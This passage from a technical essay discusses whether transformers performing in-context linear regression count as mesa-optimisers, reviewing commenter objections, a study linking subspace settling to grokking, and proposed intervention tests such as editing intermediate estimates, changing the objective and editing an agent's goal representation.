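Commenters on that post disagreed over definitions. One, davidad, called the paper "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another replied that most of the danger depends on what a system optimises. Fitting a line to examples doesn't involve predicting the real-world consequences of different actions, so the usual worries about optimisers, such as power-seeking, don't apply. A third pointed out that the 2019 definition has no such requirement, and that if only power-seeking agents counted as optimisers, gradient descent wouldn't count.

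The commenter nostalgebraist made a different objection, that these transformers don't explicitly represent an objective. They have one particular gradient formula built in, rather than computing the gradient of whatever function they are given. Switching them from squared error to absolute error would therefore require replacing the formula. Nostalgebraist considers it vacuous to call such a program an optimiser, since every program maximises some function if you choose the function to fit what the program does.

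The worked example supports this objection. A gradient step on absolute error uses only the sign of each remaining error, so the first step would add 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 to w, and the prediction would be 0.9. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so it can't extract a sign. The weights that predict 3.0 contain no setting that would change the prediction to 0.9.

The post's author accepted that it makes sense to define an optimiser as a search process that can be given a new target, but asked which cases count. A circuit might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or an experimenter might switch its loss by changing one weight. If the experimenter had to change half the circuit, it would be hard to say whether the result was the old optimiser with a new target or a new circuit.

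For a single layer, nostalgebraist is right about the 2019 definition. A deep network that improves an estimate from layer to layer is a better candidate, because it moves through possible solutions towards one with a low loss. It still lacks an explicit objective, so it meets only the weaker definition. Both kinds of network are relevant to safety only as evidence against the claim that ordinary training would never produce an internal optimisation process. They don't show whether it would produce one that makes plans to change the world.

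### When the subspace settles

The closest link between this research and grokking is Mainali and Teixeira's study of how in-context learning develops during training. They solved the training equations for one layer of linear attention on regression. If two of the four relevant blocks of weights start at zero, their average gradient is also zero, so they stay there. The subspace of the other two blocks is therefore invariant in the strict sense, at least for the average update.

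Within that subspace, the layer gains strength separately along each main direction of the input data. If a is the strength along one direction and a* is its final value, then

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\left(1 - \frac{a}{a^{*}}\right).$$

This produces an S-shaped curve. The timescale τ is inversely proportional to the square of the input's variance along that direction, so doubling the variance makes learning about four times as fast. The loss therefore falls in stages, with flat stretches between them.

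Mainali and Teixeira then asked whether larger networks settle on directions before they settle on strengths. The solved model can't answer this, because it assumes that the weights line up with the data's main directions from the start. They measured it in trained networks instead, using

$$\min_A \lVert A\,M(t) - M(\infty) \rVert,$$

where M(t) is a weight matrix during training and M(∞) is its final version. The distance is zero if some matrix A can turn the current version into the final one by recombining its rows.

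In attention-only transformers with one to four layers, this distance fell fairly early, often before or just as in-context learning emerged. In a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic, it fell much later, as the test error fell and long after the training loss had converged. Mainali and Teixeira suggest that grokking happens when a network is slow to find the right subspace, and that the strengths adjust quickly once it does.

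The timing explains less about the delay than it seems to. The distance is measured from each matrix to its final version, which belongs to the general solution. If memorising uses different directions, the distance can't reach zero until the general solution forms, whatever causes the delay. The distance is also informative here only because each attention head's combined value and output matrix has limited rank. If M(t) were square and had full rank, A could be M(∞)M(t)⁻¹, which would make the distance exactly zero even if M(t) were random.

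Even if the measurement is reliable, it gives the same kind of signal for very different algorithms. The grokked network adds by rotation, and earlier research attributes in-context learning in shallow transformers to induction heads. Neither is an optimiser. A settled subspace shows that the network has found the directions of its final solution, but not what that solution is.

### Could a compact subspace reveal an optimiser?

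Not by its size. A lookup rule, a formula and an optimiser can each work with only one or two numbers:

| Procedure | What the network has to hold | Dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup rule: "are" after a plural subject | whether the subject is plural | 1 |
| Formula: addition by rotation | an angle at one frequency | 2 |
| Optimiser: the gradient steps in the example | the current estimate of w | 1 |

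Any of these subspaces could pass Schiffman's tests of sufficiency and necessity. An optimiser can also need many dimensions. For example, an optimiser that fits a matrix turning ten numbers into ten others has to estimate 100 parameters.

The movement inside a subspace isn't decisive evidence of mesa-optimisation either. In the worked example, each gradient step halves the remaining error, so a matrix fitted to the errors from layer to layer would have an eigenvalue of 0.5. Schiffman's Markov chain also has an eigenvalue of 0.5, but there it describes how quickly the current symbol becomes less useful for predicting later ones. An experimenter who saw only the eigenvalue couldn't tell whether it came from gradient descent or from tracking the Markov chain.

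Components of the training trajectory are even less informative about mesa-optimisation, because training could follow a nearly straight path and produce a lookup table, or follow a winding path and produce a planner.

A compact subspace is still useful for intervention experiments, because editing two dimensions and observing the effect on later layers is much easier than editing thousands.

### Tests that would tell them apart

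One test is to find the intermediate estimates and change them. Suppose a network seems to hold w = 1.5 after its second layer, and the experimenter changes this to 3. If the next layer takes a gradient step, it will compute the new errors and move w back to 2.5, for a prediction of 7.5. If it only adds a correction computed before the edit, w will go from 3 to 3.25 and the prediction will be 9.75. The edit has to include the errors stored at the example positions, because otherwise even an optimiser would use the old ones. In the addition circuit, changing the angle for 8 to the angle for 9 should produce the answer for 9, because later layers have nothing to correct it against.

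Changing the answers in the examples would distinguish gradient descent from the method that rescales the query, because the estimate of w depends on the answers while the rescaled query depends only on the inputs. If the experimenter replaced (2, 4) with (2, 1), the intermediate values would change under gradient descent but stay at 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 under the rescaling method.

Unusual inputs can also distinguish algorithms that agree on ordinary ones. Doubling every number in the example pairs gives (2, 4) and (4, 8), which still lie on y = 2x. For a query of 3, an exact solver still predicts 6. Gradient descent with a step of 0.1 now overshoots, and its successive predictions are 12, 0 and 12. An induction head copies 8. This test wouldn't work well on a network that first normalises the size of its inputs.

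The test most relevant to the 2019 definition is to change the objective. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their networks new regression data but kept squared error as the loss. Suppose we add a faulty third pair, (1, 10), to the original examples. Minimising squared error then gives a prediction of 10 for the query, while minimising absolute error gives 6, as it would without the faulty pair. A network that could switch from 10 to 6 when instructed to minimise a different error, including kinds of error absent from its training, would have something like an explicit objective. A network with one built-in formula would still predict 10.

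To test an agent for mesa-optimisation, an experimenter would look for an internal representation of its goal and edit it. If an agent trained to reach red things has such a goal, changing "red" to "blue" should make it go to blue things, even in mazes unlike any in training. Schiffman's reversal of the agreement axis is a similar edit, but that axis represents a fact about the subject of the sentence, and a simple lookup rule using that fact would respond to the edit in the same way.

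A lookup table could also pass an easy version of the maze test if it stored one set of routes for red and another for blue, so the new mazes must differ enough that stored routes fail. An agent that solves them might be comparing plans, or it might be following a general rule such as "turn towards the target colour". To find out, the experimenter could look for representations of routes that the agent considered and rejected, then change the estimated value of one of them. If the agent compares plans, raising the value of a rejected route far enough should make the agent take it.
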